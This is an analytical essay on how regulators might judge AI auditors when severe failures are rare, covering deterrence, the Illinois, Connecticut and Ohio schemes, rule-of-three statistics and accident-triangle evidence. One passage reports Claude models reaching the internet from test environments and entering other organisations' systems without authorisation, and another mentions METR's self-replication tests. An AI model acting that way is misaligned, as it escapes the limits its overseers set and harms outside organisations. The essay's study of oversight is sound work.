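# Judging AI auditors when serious incidents are rare: whether skill at spotting small deviations shows skill at preventing large failures

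## Why a good AI auditor is hard to recognise

An AI auditor is an organisation that checks an AI developer or its systems, independently of the developer, and reports what it finds. The idea comes from older trades such as accounting, where outsiders examine a firm's books for people who cannot do so themselves. Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly judged their own safety, and governments have begun to want independent checks. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. Connecticut has passed a law to trial state-approved private auditors. In September 2026, six large technology companies signed an accord at the White House that includes outside evaluation.

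Regulators most want these auditors to protect against severe failures. A severe failure is a dangerous fault or practice, such as a model that can break into other organisations' computers or a developer that hides a bad safety result, whether or not it has caused harm yet. An incident is an event in which a failure causes visible harm. Severe failures are rare, and a good auditor makes them rarer because developers take more care when they expect to be caught. So an auditor with nothing serious to report may be excellent, or it may be useless and happen to have clients without severe failures.

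One remedy is to judge auditors by how well they spot small deviations, meaning minor departures from safety norms that do little or no harm themselves. These happen often enough for us to count them. But this works only if auditors who are good at finding small deviations are also good at finding severe failures, which cannot be assumed.

### What AI auditors check

A UK government review sorted AI audits into three kinds. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a game-theory study of how governments might reward AI auditors, uses the same categories.

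Governance audits check that a company follows set procedures and principles. The auditor might ask whether the developer has a written safety plan, whether staff followed it, and who approved the last release. The EU's AI Act requires such audits for certain systems. Empirical audits measure how a deployed system affects its users and society. They have found racial bias in predictions of reoffending and gambling advertisements aimed at children. Technical audits look for ways a system can fail. In 2023, the non-profit research organisation METR tested whether an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could carry out a plan to replicate themselves. Neither completed the plan, but they solved many of the subtasks, and METR argued that it was no longer obvious that later models would fail too.

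After a clean governance audit, a regulator knows that the company followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures work. According to Bova et al., only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence about the systems themselves. These audits are also expensive, because they need people with experience of very large models, who are scarce outside the companies that build them. The UK review found that these audits seldom target cutting-edge systems. Governance audits are by far the most common in current regulation.

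Technical tests also have weaknesses. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, which itself tests models, lists false confidence and developers fitting their systems to the audit among the risks. It also says that behavioural tests cannot guarantee that a system is safe.

Skill in one kind of audit does not necessarily carry over to another. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a firm that sells AI assurance, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, from assurance professionals, who know how to assess governance and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A judgement that an auditor is good should therefore specify which kinds of problem the auditor is good at finding.

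### Audit quality and the detection rate

Accounting's standard definition of audit quality comes from Linda DeAngelo's 1981 article *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*. She defined it as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Discovering a breach takes competence and effort, while reporting it takes independence, since the client who pays the auditor may not want it reported.

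The definition carries over to AI if "breach" means a departure from a safety norm, large or small. For failures of a given kind:

audit quality = detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of existing failures of that kind that the auditor finds. The reporting rate is the share of those findings that the auditor reports. A missed failure is one that existed at the time of the audit but is not in the report, whether the auditor overlooked it or kept quiet about it.

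Suppose an auditor checks systems that contain 50 severe failures, finds 40 of them and reports 30. Its detection rate is 40/50, or 0.8, and its reporting rate is 30/40, or 0.75. Its audit quality is the product of the two, 0.6, and 20 failures go unreported. A regulator sees only the 30 reported failures and cannot calculate audit quality without the total, which nobody knows. A second auditor that reports 10 failures could be much worse than the first, or it could have checked well-run companies that had only 10 failures and reported them all.

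The words "of a given kind" also matter because an auditor's detection rate can vary with the kind of problem. An auditor might find 90% of the gaps in a developer's safety paperwork but only 5% of the dangerous abilities in its models. An average of those two rates would not be useful.

Bova et al. combine finding and reporting into one number, the chance that an auditor reveals an unsafe company. Their main illustrations assume this chance is 0.6 for a high-quality auditor, which has paid for good tools and staff, and 0 for a low-quality one. They write that it is not clear in advance what detection rate to expect from real auditors, or whether governments can do much to shape it. A low rate may come from too little time or too few staff to check the work. It may also come from a failure to anticipate new safety concerns in the latest models, which more money may not fix. They think a government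 or another independent observer could infer the rate, perhaps by estimating how reliable current audits of advanced AI are across related sectors, but they also raise the objection that the answer may arrive too late to change course.

### How deterrence hides an auditor's skill

The model in *Both eyes open* shows why counting an auditor's findings is a poor substitute for knowing its detection rate. Auditors first decide whether to invest in quality, and each AI company sees that choice before deciding how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and "conditional" companies develop their systems safely only if they see that their auditor is good.

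Take a conditional company and give it the high-quality auditor. The company behaves safely, so the auditor finds nothing. Now give the same company the low-quality auditor. The company cuts corners, and the auditor, whose detection rate is zero, again finds nothing. One auditor has prevented unsafe development and the other has done no work worth paying for, yet their reports are equally blank. What can separate them comes later: the unsafe company causes a disaster, or the government discovers the unsafe behaviour by its own efforts. (This is also why Bova et al. warn against paying auditors only for what they catch.)

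The result assumes that developers can judge an auditor's quality before they choose how to behave. If they knew no more about auditors than the regulator does, a strong auditor would keep finding failures, and those findings would show the regulator that it was strong. Developers probably do know more, because they watch the auditor's staff at work, read its questions and, under several enacted or proposed schemes, choose the auditor themselves. They don't need to know the exact detection rate for the result to hold.

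Bova et al. also expect safety standards to be "endogenous", meaning that auditing itself changes them. If audits deter unsafe practices, there will be very few large failures, so people will notice smaller departures from safety norms and may press for higher standards. A deviation considered trivial in the first year of auditing can count as a violation in the fifth. With almost no incidents to go on, a regulator comparing auditors will be tempted to grade them on how well they spot these smaller deviations.

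Bova et al. think it may often be fair to judge auditors by how well they spot small deviations, provided there is "sufficient overlap" between the methods that detect the smaller risks and the risks that the regulator wants to prevent. Overlap here is the extent to which the methods and skills that find small deviations also find severe failures. Their discussion is only a few sentences long. They don't explain how to measure overlap or how much would be sufficient, and they leave to future work the question of how auditing changes the meaning of safety standards over time. These remarks are in the 2024 journal article. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), an earlier preprint about markets for private regulators, had already presented the model.

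In another invented example of overlap, two auditors visit a developer that has failed to record a few of its safety tests. One compares the test records with the bills for computing time, sees that they do not match, and asks what the extra computing was for. The same comparison could expose a large training run that the developer had kept secret. The other auditor works through a checklist of required documents and notices that the records of those tests are missing. This auditor might find such gaps more reliably than the first, but a checklist would not uncover a secret training run whose documents nobody had asked for. A score that counts small deviations would not distinguish the two auditors.

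Rising standards also make records hard to compare over time. If smaller deviations start to count as violations, an auditor can report more violations each year while its clients become safer and its own skill stays the same. The deviations that attract attention may be the ones that are easy to see. A late filing is easy to spot, but it is probably a weaker sign of danger than a safety test that engineers quietly made easier, which is hard to spot.

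Incidents are not yet as rare as in the scenario Bova et al. describe. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases that Anthropic reported in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Regulators therefore now have some incidents to learn from, mostly because the companies disclosed them. Successful auditing would make incidents rare, and the rules for choosing auditors are being developed before anyone has seen that happen.

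### Who needs a way to judge auditors now

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to make them retain an independent auditor. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Annual audits start on 1 January 2028, but according to Wilson Sonsini, a company always gets at least 90 days from the date it becomes a large frontier developer.

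Cooley (2026) read the act as part of a shift in what regulators ask of companies, from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that the processes operate as intended. The audit is still mainly a governance audit, and the report must address whether the developer substantially complied with the act's requirements for a safety framework. The auditor gets access to all the materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted copies of documents that the developer publishes in redacted form.

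DLA Piper (2026) describes provisions on auditors' independence, appropriate experience and respect for the developer's security and confidentiality rules. These provisions cover who the auditor is and how it conducts itself, so an auditor could meet all of them and still have a low detection rate. Developers must keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see them. If a severe failure came to light in 2030, the 2029 report would still exist, but state officials might have to struggle to get the full version before they could tell whether the auditor had missed something.

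Connecticut, Virginia and California have considered approving AI auditors themselves. A private auditor with a state licence or approval is usually called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Connecticut has gone furthest, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not shield it entirely from liability. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the model.

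California's SB 813, an earlier bill of the same type, appears to have failed in the 2026 session, and LawAI expect similar proposals to return. Under the 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated the private bodies.

LawAI's main complaint is that under these frameworks the developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. In DeAngelo's terms, this threatens the reporting rate. It also makes the detection rate harder to learn, because a developer looking for a lenient auditor has a strong reason to keep what it knows about auditors to itself.

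Ohio's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill introduced in the 2025–26 session, sets out how a state might license and remove an IVO. Applicants would send the attorney general a plan that names the risks they intend to verify and defines an acceptable level of mitigation for each. For every risk, the plan must include "measurable outcome metrics that are reasonable proxies" for reaching that level, with baselines, targets, data sources and measurement methods. The attorney general would grant a licence if the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and every element of the plan is adequate.

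A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. In the Ohio bill, proxies are supposed to show that a verified AI system keeps a risk at an acceptable level. But the attorney general has to approve the plan before granting a licence, so the choice of proxies becomes part of the test of the auditor. The applicant proposes the proxies, and the clause gives no test for whether they are reasonable. An IVO that wanted to verify protection against cyberattacks could propose counting small security lapses. The attorney general would then have to decide whether a developer with few small lapses is also unlikely to have a severe one, and whether an auditor that finds small lapses would also find severe ones.

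The bill lists five grounds on which the attorney general must revoke a licence, subject to a power to let the organisation put things right first:

- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
- advances in technology make its methods obsolete;
- a system that it verified causes a material harm of the type it was supposed to prevent.

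The last ground depends on an incident, so it applies only after harm has occurred, and it does not adjust for how much the organisation has verified. An IVO with a hundred verified systems has many more chances to lose its licence this way than an equally skilled one with two. An IVO whose clients have not yet hurt anyone passes, however many failures it has missed. The annual reports that the bill requires would give the state aggregated results of the assessments and the remedies prescribed, but these again cover only the failures that the auditor found.

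Verification would be voluntary, but a verified company would be presumed not liable for injuries arising from the verified risk. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence to rebut that presumption. If the IVO is poor, the presumption protects a company that did not earn it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, in Congress on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by September. OpenAI has endorsed the plan for third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure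 that would require independent audits of AI models*), but the bill has not yet become law.

*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) relays the sponsors' summary of the bill, which would give developers duties that vary with their size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments. The summary does not describe how anyone would approve an auditor, judge its work or remove it. The sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, so any rules Congress sets for auditors could matter more than anything Illinois or Connecticut decides.

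President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Mascellino describes the accord's four layers. Companies should run internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team should check that the controls operate as intended, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

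The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to later "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

On paper, the outside auditor has to do more under the accord than under the Illinois rules, because checking whether controls work can call for technical tests. But Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. The board committee would be best placed to notice, but it belongs to the company under audit. Desai's proposals include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, open methods and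 independent review of the auditors' work. Her firm would presumably do well under such rules, so the details call for some caution, but the gap is real. Of these four measures, only the review would assess how well an auditor had done the job, and the reviewer would still need some way to find out what the auditor had missed.

### Five answers

Regulators could grade auditors on how well they spot small deviations, which makes sense if small and severe failures share causes and the same methods find both. Critics reject such grades because severe failures may have different causes, in which case practice on minor lapses teaches an auditor little about them. A tester could plant known faults and count how many the auditor finds, whereas in an ordinary audit nobody knows the total number of faults. Inspectors could review an auditor's files, as they do in accounting, or a second auditor could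 repeat the audit independently. Governments could also penalise auditors for the failures they miss, which would give auditors a reason to improve even while nobody can measure their skill.

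## What a record without incidents can and cannot show

If an auditor has never been caught missing a severe failure, a regulator still needs to know how many severe failures the auditor has faced and how many of its misses anyone would have noticed. The calculations below use invented auditors and audits. Each auditor reports everything it finds, so its only misses are failures it overlooked.

### The rule of three

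Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (J. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives them a formula called the rule of three. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, we can be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than about 3/n.

The formula comes from asking how bad the risk could be before a clean run became surprising. If the true risk is p, the chance of n patients in a row without a complication is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

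(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the rule for surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or no complications. They recommended it for n above 30. Below that, solving the equation exactly is better.

For an auditor, p is the miss rate, or the share of severe failures it fails to find. n is the number of severe failures it has faced, not the number of audits it has done. If an auditor has 200 clean audits but only one of those clients had a severe failure, n is 1, so the auditor cannot claim a miss rate below 3/200, or 1.5%.

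Suppose one audit in 200 encounters a severe failure and an auditor does 40 audits a year. The auditor will then encounter one every five years on average. The table shows what it could prove by never missing one.

| Severe failures faced, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Average time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 years |
| 5 | 45% | 25 years |
| 10 | 26% | 50 years |
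| 30 | 9.5% | 150 years |
| 100 | 3% | 500 years |

Some auditors will not be tested even once, because the chance of meeting no severe failure in five years is (199/200)^200, or 37%. This chance is the same for a superb auditor and a useless one.

The upper limit is a worst case, and a regulator may want a best guess instead. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose estimating the risk as 2/(5n) when nothing has gone wrong in n trials, and as the observed proportion otherwise. They argue that the rule of three works poorly for comparing two records, because people end up comparing a worst case for one with an average for the other. In one example, a hospital had two serious complications in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a risk of 0.4%. It then introduced an X-ray check and had none in the next 125. Their formula gives 0.32%, which they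 read as an improvement, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%, which doesn't show whether the risk fell.

The rule of three seems the safer guide here. If the X-ray check had done nothing and the risk had stayed at 0.4%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of completing 125 insertions without a complication. The other formula has a similar weakness with auditors. An auditor that met two severe failures and caught both would get an estimated miss rate of 20%, and one that met ten and caught them all would get 4%. The second has given more evidence of skill, but perhaps only because it met more failures.

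Bayesian statisticians would start from what they already believe about an auditor and update that belief as evidence arrives. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this when an event has not yet occurred, and warns that using cautious 95% limits in later decisions can backfire. For example, a regulator that assumed every new auditor missed 95% of severe failures would license none of them. The Bayesian approach avoids this, but with so few severe failures the result would depend mostly on the starting belief, which would have to come from other evidence about the auditor.

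### How long it takes to compare two auditors

A regulator choosing between auditors may only need to know which is better. Suppose one finds 60% of severe failures and the other 30%. The regulator wants at most a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equally good auditors (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions requires about 42 severe failures per auditor. At one severe failure per 200 audits, each auditor would need about 8,400 audits, or 210 years of work.

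The result depends heavily on how common severe failures are, which nobody knows. If one audit in 20 involved a severe failure, the comparison would take 840 audits per auditor, or 21 years, which is still too slow for a field whose systems change every few months. A larger gap in skill would also shorten the comparison. A regulator would need only about seven severe failures per auditor to tell an auditor that finds 90% of them from one that finds 10%, but if only one audit in 200 involved a severe failure, that would still take 35 years.

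Pooling the records of many auditors would be quicker and could show whether auditors as a group find most severe failures. But it wouldn't show which auditors the regulator should license.

### Misses that never come to light

All these calculations assume that the regulator learns of every miss. In practice it learns of one only if something exposes it, such as an incident, a whistleblower or a later audit. Call the chance of this q, and call the true detection rate d. The regulator can only count failures that somebody has found, so the detection rate it sees is:

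apparent detection rate = d / (d + (1 − d)q)

Suppose that q, the chance that a missed failure comes to light, is 0.1, and that two auditors each face 100 severe failures. The weaker auditor finds 30 and misses 70, of which seven come to light, so it appears to have found 30 out of 37, or 81%. The stronger auditor finds 60 and misses 40, of which four come to light, so it appears to have found 60 out of 64, or 94%. Both look good, and the true gap of 30 percentage points appears to be only 13. To tell them apart with the same confidence as before, the regulator would need more than 200 severe failures per auditor instead of 42. If q were zero, any auditor that found at least one failure would have an apparent detection rate of 100%.

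A regulator that knew q could calculate the true rate from the apparent one, but small errors in q would change the result a great deal. An apparent rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of 82% if half of all misses come to light, 47% if a tenth do, and 15% if one in 50 does.

The chance that a miss comes to light can also differ between auditors, which may lead a regulator to rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the weaker auditor works for secretive developers and only 5% of its misses come to light, while the stronger one works for open developers and half of its misses do. The weaker auditor could then appear to find 90% of severe failures and the stronger one 75%. More audits would not correct this ranking and would make the regulator more confident in it.

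### Deterrence and unequal clients

Deterrence leaves a good auditor with fewer findings and can also lower its measured detection rate, because developers will mostly fix the problems they expect the auditor to catch.

Suppose that half of all severe failures are obvious and half are subtle. A strong auditor finds 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. A weak auditor finds 50% and 10%, or 30% overall. The strong auditor's clients know that it would catch the obvious failures, so they fix those in advance. That leaves only the subtle ones, and the auditor finds 30% of them. The weak auditor's clients fix nothing in advance, so it finds 30% of all failures. The two auditors then have the same measured detection rate, even if every miss is later discovered.

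Auditors also have different clients. Where developers choose their own auditors, as LawAI expect under the US verification schemes, nothing ensures that each auditor gets a fair mix of clients. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors that they think will judge them favourably, but add that some may pay more for prestige. Risky developers might mostly choose lenient auditors, or careful developers famous ones, so a regulator cannot assume that the bias runs in one direction.

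Differences between clients can outweigh any difference in skill. Suppose a weak auditor finds 30% of severe failures but has careful clients, of whom one in 1,000 has a severe failure. A strong auditor finds 60%, but one in 50 of its clients has a severe failure. Over 10,000 audits each, the weak auditor would miss seven severe failures and the strong one 80. A regulator that compared the number of later disasters would pick the wrong auditor.

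The regulator could assign auditors to developers at random, which would even out the risks across auditors over time. It could also adjust for each developer's risk, if it had a trustworthy way to measure it. Neither step would reveal problems that auditors missed or increase the number of severe failures to learn from.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software will have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, a target often quoted for civil aircraft. The target is not excessively strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

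They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only even odds of running another 1,000 without one. Even odds of a billion hours would require watching it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe before testing that the program will run that long without failure.

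Longer testing also brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing exposes the most active faults first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Under a successful audit regime, common failures might likewise disappear first, and evidence about the rest might arrive more slowly each year.

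When testing is short, a developer's good record can add to the evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past attempts, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, an auditor that has caught three out of three severe failures has an 80% chance of catching the next. An auditor that has never faced a severe failure gets 50%, but only because we have no evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good track record and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

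They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their message still held. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was trustworthy. They also objected to readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and they wanted the industry to collect more evidence and keep less of it secret.

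The comparison with auditors is imperfect. Nobody expects an auditor to miss only one severe failure in a billion, and 42 severe failures is a tiny sample by the standards of aviation software. But an engineer can collect more evidence by leaving a program running overnight, whereas an auditor encounters severe failures only when its clients have them or someone plants faults for it to find.

One option Littlewood and Strigini describe is to avoid depending on a claim that nobody can prove. Under guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, designers were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged them to add separate safety mechanisms. A government could likewise assume that an unproven auditor misses many severe failures and keep other safeguards in place.

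### Loans that almost never default

Banks have to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, even in groups where nobody has defaulted for years, such as governments and other banks. An estimate of zero for these groups would be imprudent. Pluto and Tasche proposed a solution in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2005). In *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2023), Grigutis calls it widely used.

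Their example has 800 borrowers in three grades, with 100 in A (the safest), 400 in B and 300 in C. None has defaulted. The bank assumes that A is no riskier than B and B is no riskier than C. The worst case for A is then that all three grades are equally risky, in which case all 800 borrowers count as evidence about A. By the exact version of the rule of three, the default probability for A is at most 0.37% at 95% confidence. For B, the bank can use the 700 borrowers in B and C, which gives a limit of 0.43%. For C, it can use only the 300 in C, which gives 0.99%.

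The same approach could help with auditors. Suppose auditors in the top, middle and bottom grades have faced two, four and six severe failures respectively and missed none. On its own record, the top grade could have a miss rate as high as 78%. If we trust the grades, we can count all 12 failures, and the limit falls to 22%.

But the method assumes the ranking is already known, and the ranking is what a regulator of auditors most wants to find out. If the regulator ranked auditors by how well they spot small deviations, the 22% figure would hold only if that ranking were also correct for severe failures. Pluto and Tasche had better reason to trust their ranking, because banks already grade borrowers on their finances. They still list as an open question how many defaults in the better grades should make a bank doubt its grading.

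The limits also depend on borrowers defaulting independently. In a recession, many default at once, so 800 borrowers in one good year are weaker evidence than they appear. When Pluto and Tasche allowed for a modest correlation, using the lowest value in the international banking rules for company loans, the limit for grade A rose from 0.37% to 1.31%. Five years without a default lowered it to 0.16%, because good luck in the economy is unlikely to last that long. Auditors with the same tests and training will also tend to miss the same failures, so a dozen catches by similar auditors may provide only as much evidence as a few by independent ones.

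The limit also depends on the confidence level, which somebody has to choose. Without correlation, the limit for grade A is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%, almost ten times higher. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels and think supervisors may have to set one by judgement and apply it to everyone. A regulator of auditors would face the same choice.

Banks have a large advantage over such a regulator because they know when a borrower stops paying. The method can extract more information from a short record only if the record is complete, so it does not protect against hidden misses.

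### What AI incident databases record

A public record of AI incidents might help by exposing failures that auditors missed. The AI Incident Database, which TIME's Booth (2026) describes as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, is one of the main attempts at such a record. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, bringing the numbering to Incident 1618. An earlier roundup by Atherton reports 108 new entries between November 2025 and January 2026.

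This does not mean that harm rose by 37%. Atherton warns against treating clusters of entries as measures of how common harm is. The summer batch contains many entries from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press. It also includes events from years earlier, such as a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland. The largest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25. A developer's safety auditor would be more interested in the 11 entries on AI agents and cybersecurity. In one, an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees.

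The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles and counts hazards as well as incidents. It listed about 18,935 in November 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. Its total is more than ten times that of the AI Incident Database, which shows how much these totals depend on what each project counts. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share also depends on how much journalists write about AI for other reasons.

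Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps revising its counts for past years. The MIT *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a project that uses language models to sort the database's entries by type of risk and severity, because people could not keep up with the volume. Sorting makes the entries easier to compare, but it cannot add incidents that nobody reported.

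*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that such counts do not yield rates because a rate also needs a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. According to the security firm RockCyber, the 2026 AI Index gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 55%. Incidents per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled in 2025, but rose by 24% if use grew by only a quarter. Better reporting could also have produced the whole increase.

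Santoro considers driverless cars the one area of AI that largely escapes the problem, because companies and regulators can count both crashes and miles. Elsewhere, it is often unclear what to count. In a hospital, the denominator could be every AI output, every decision in which a clinician responds to AI advice, or every patient visit during which the system is running. Each would give a different rate for the same harms. Santoro adds that a rate of harm per AI-assisted decision would still not show that the AI caused the harm.

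To judge an auditor, a regulator would need another denominator, the number of severe faults in the systems the auditor examined. Incidents per mile driven can measure how safe a car is, but not how many of its faults an auditor overlooked. For each incident, the regulator would also have to find out who had audited the system and whether the fault was already there during the audit.

Better reporting would still bring more missed failures to light. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that AI lacks a standard way to track what happens after systems are released. They propose mandatory reports of a narrow set of very serious events and voluntary reports of lesser ones. If such a scheme raised the chance that a miss comes to light from 10% to 50%, the auditor that really finds 30% of severe failures would appear to find 46% instead of 81%,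 and the one that finds 60% would appear to find 75% instead of 94%. The apparent gap between them would be 29 percentage points, close to the real gap of 30, but the regulator would still have to wait for dozens of severe failures before it could trust the difference.

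## The case for small deviations: shared causes and shared methods

A regulator would need about 42 severe failures per auditor to tell an auditor that finds 60% of them from one that finds 30%, which could take 210 years. Small deviations would accumulate much faster. Suppose the average audit contains five of them and the two auditors' detection rates for them differ by the same amount. At 40 audits a year, each auditor would encounter 42 small deviations in about 11 weeks. Deviations at the same developer will often resemble one another, so the regulator would need more than 42, but even ten times as many would take only about two years.

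Two claims could support the view that skill at finding small deviations carries over to severe failures. The first is that small and severe failures share causes, and the second is that the same methods find both. Only the second claim is directly about auditors. If the causes are shared, a regulator should worry about a developer with many small deviations, but the auditor who counted them might still have missed a severe failure there.

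### Shared causes: Heinrich's triangle

The best-known argument for shared causes comes from workplace safety. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich published a study of accident records from insurance companies. He wrote that for each major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. The numbers form a triangle with the major injury at the top. Frank Bird later drew a new triangle from a much larger set of accident reports. His best-known version, from 1969, has 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury.

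The reasoning behind the triangles matters more than the exact numbers. If workers on a building site leave tools near the edge of a scaffold, most of the tools that fall hit nobody, a few bruise someone, and very occasionally one kills. The cause is the same each time, and the outcome depends on luck. A manager who records every falling tool can learn about the habit within weeks and put up a barrier, rather than finding out only after a death. This is the case for near-miss reporting, in which workers report events that could have caused harm but didn't. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* lists British railways, German industry and Australian mining among the sectors that analyse such events.

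At an AI developer, a near miss might be a test environment someone accidentally left connected to the internet. This would be harmless with most models, but it could be a severe failure with a model that is good at breaking into computers.

Some evidence suggests that minor and severe accidents share causes. In *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers*, failure to secure equipment or warn people was the most common unsafe act at every level of severity. It accounted for 41% of injuries without disability, 38% of injuries with disability and 28% of deaths. But the causes overlapped only partly, since 40% of the deaths involved transport, compared with less than 9% of the other injuries.

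Heinrich's own numbers are weak evidence because nobody can check them. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to dispel what he considered a myth, that reducing minor accidents reduces severe ones in proportion. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Manuele complained in an earlier book that Heinrich's original files do not exist and that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, add that it is unclear whether Heinrich's records covered one workplace or a whole industry. Industry-wide records could form a neat triangle even if all the deaths happened at some workplaces and all the minor injuries at others, in which case a manager could not use the triangle to predict deaths at one site.

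### Deaths in American mines

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested the idea workplace by workplace, using public data. American mines must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events that injure nobody, such as unplanned roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 and used the incidents at each mine in one year to predict whether anyone would die there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had a year with at least one death.

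Mines averaged 1.76 reportable events without injury in the year before a death, compared with 0.12 in the year before a year without deaths. Some of this gap reflects size, since mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. But a gap remained when Yorio and Moore counted events per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time workers do in a year. The averages were then 1.21 and 0.18.

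They also estimated how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death in the following year:

| Type of incident | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

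Most of the apparent effect disappears in the last column, and no clear effect remains for ordinary injuries. Oddly, events that hurt nobody predicted deaths, while ordinary injuries did not. Yorio and Moore speculate that the injury-free events share more causes with deaths than ordinary injuries do. About three quarters of these events were falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. An injury such as a twisted ankle can keep a miner off work for a week without indicating a weak roof.

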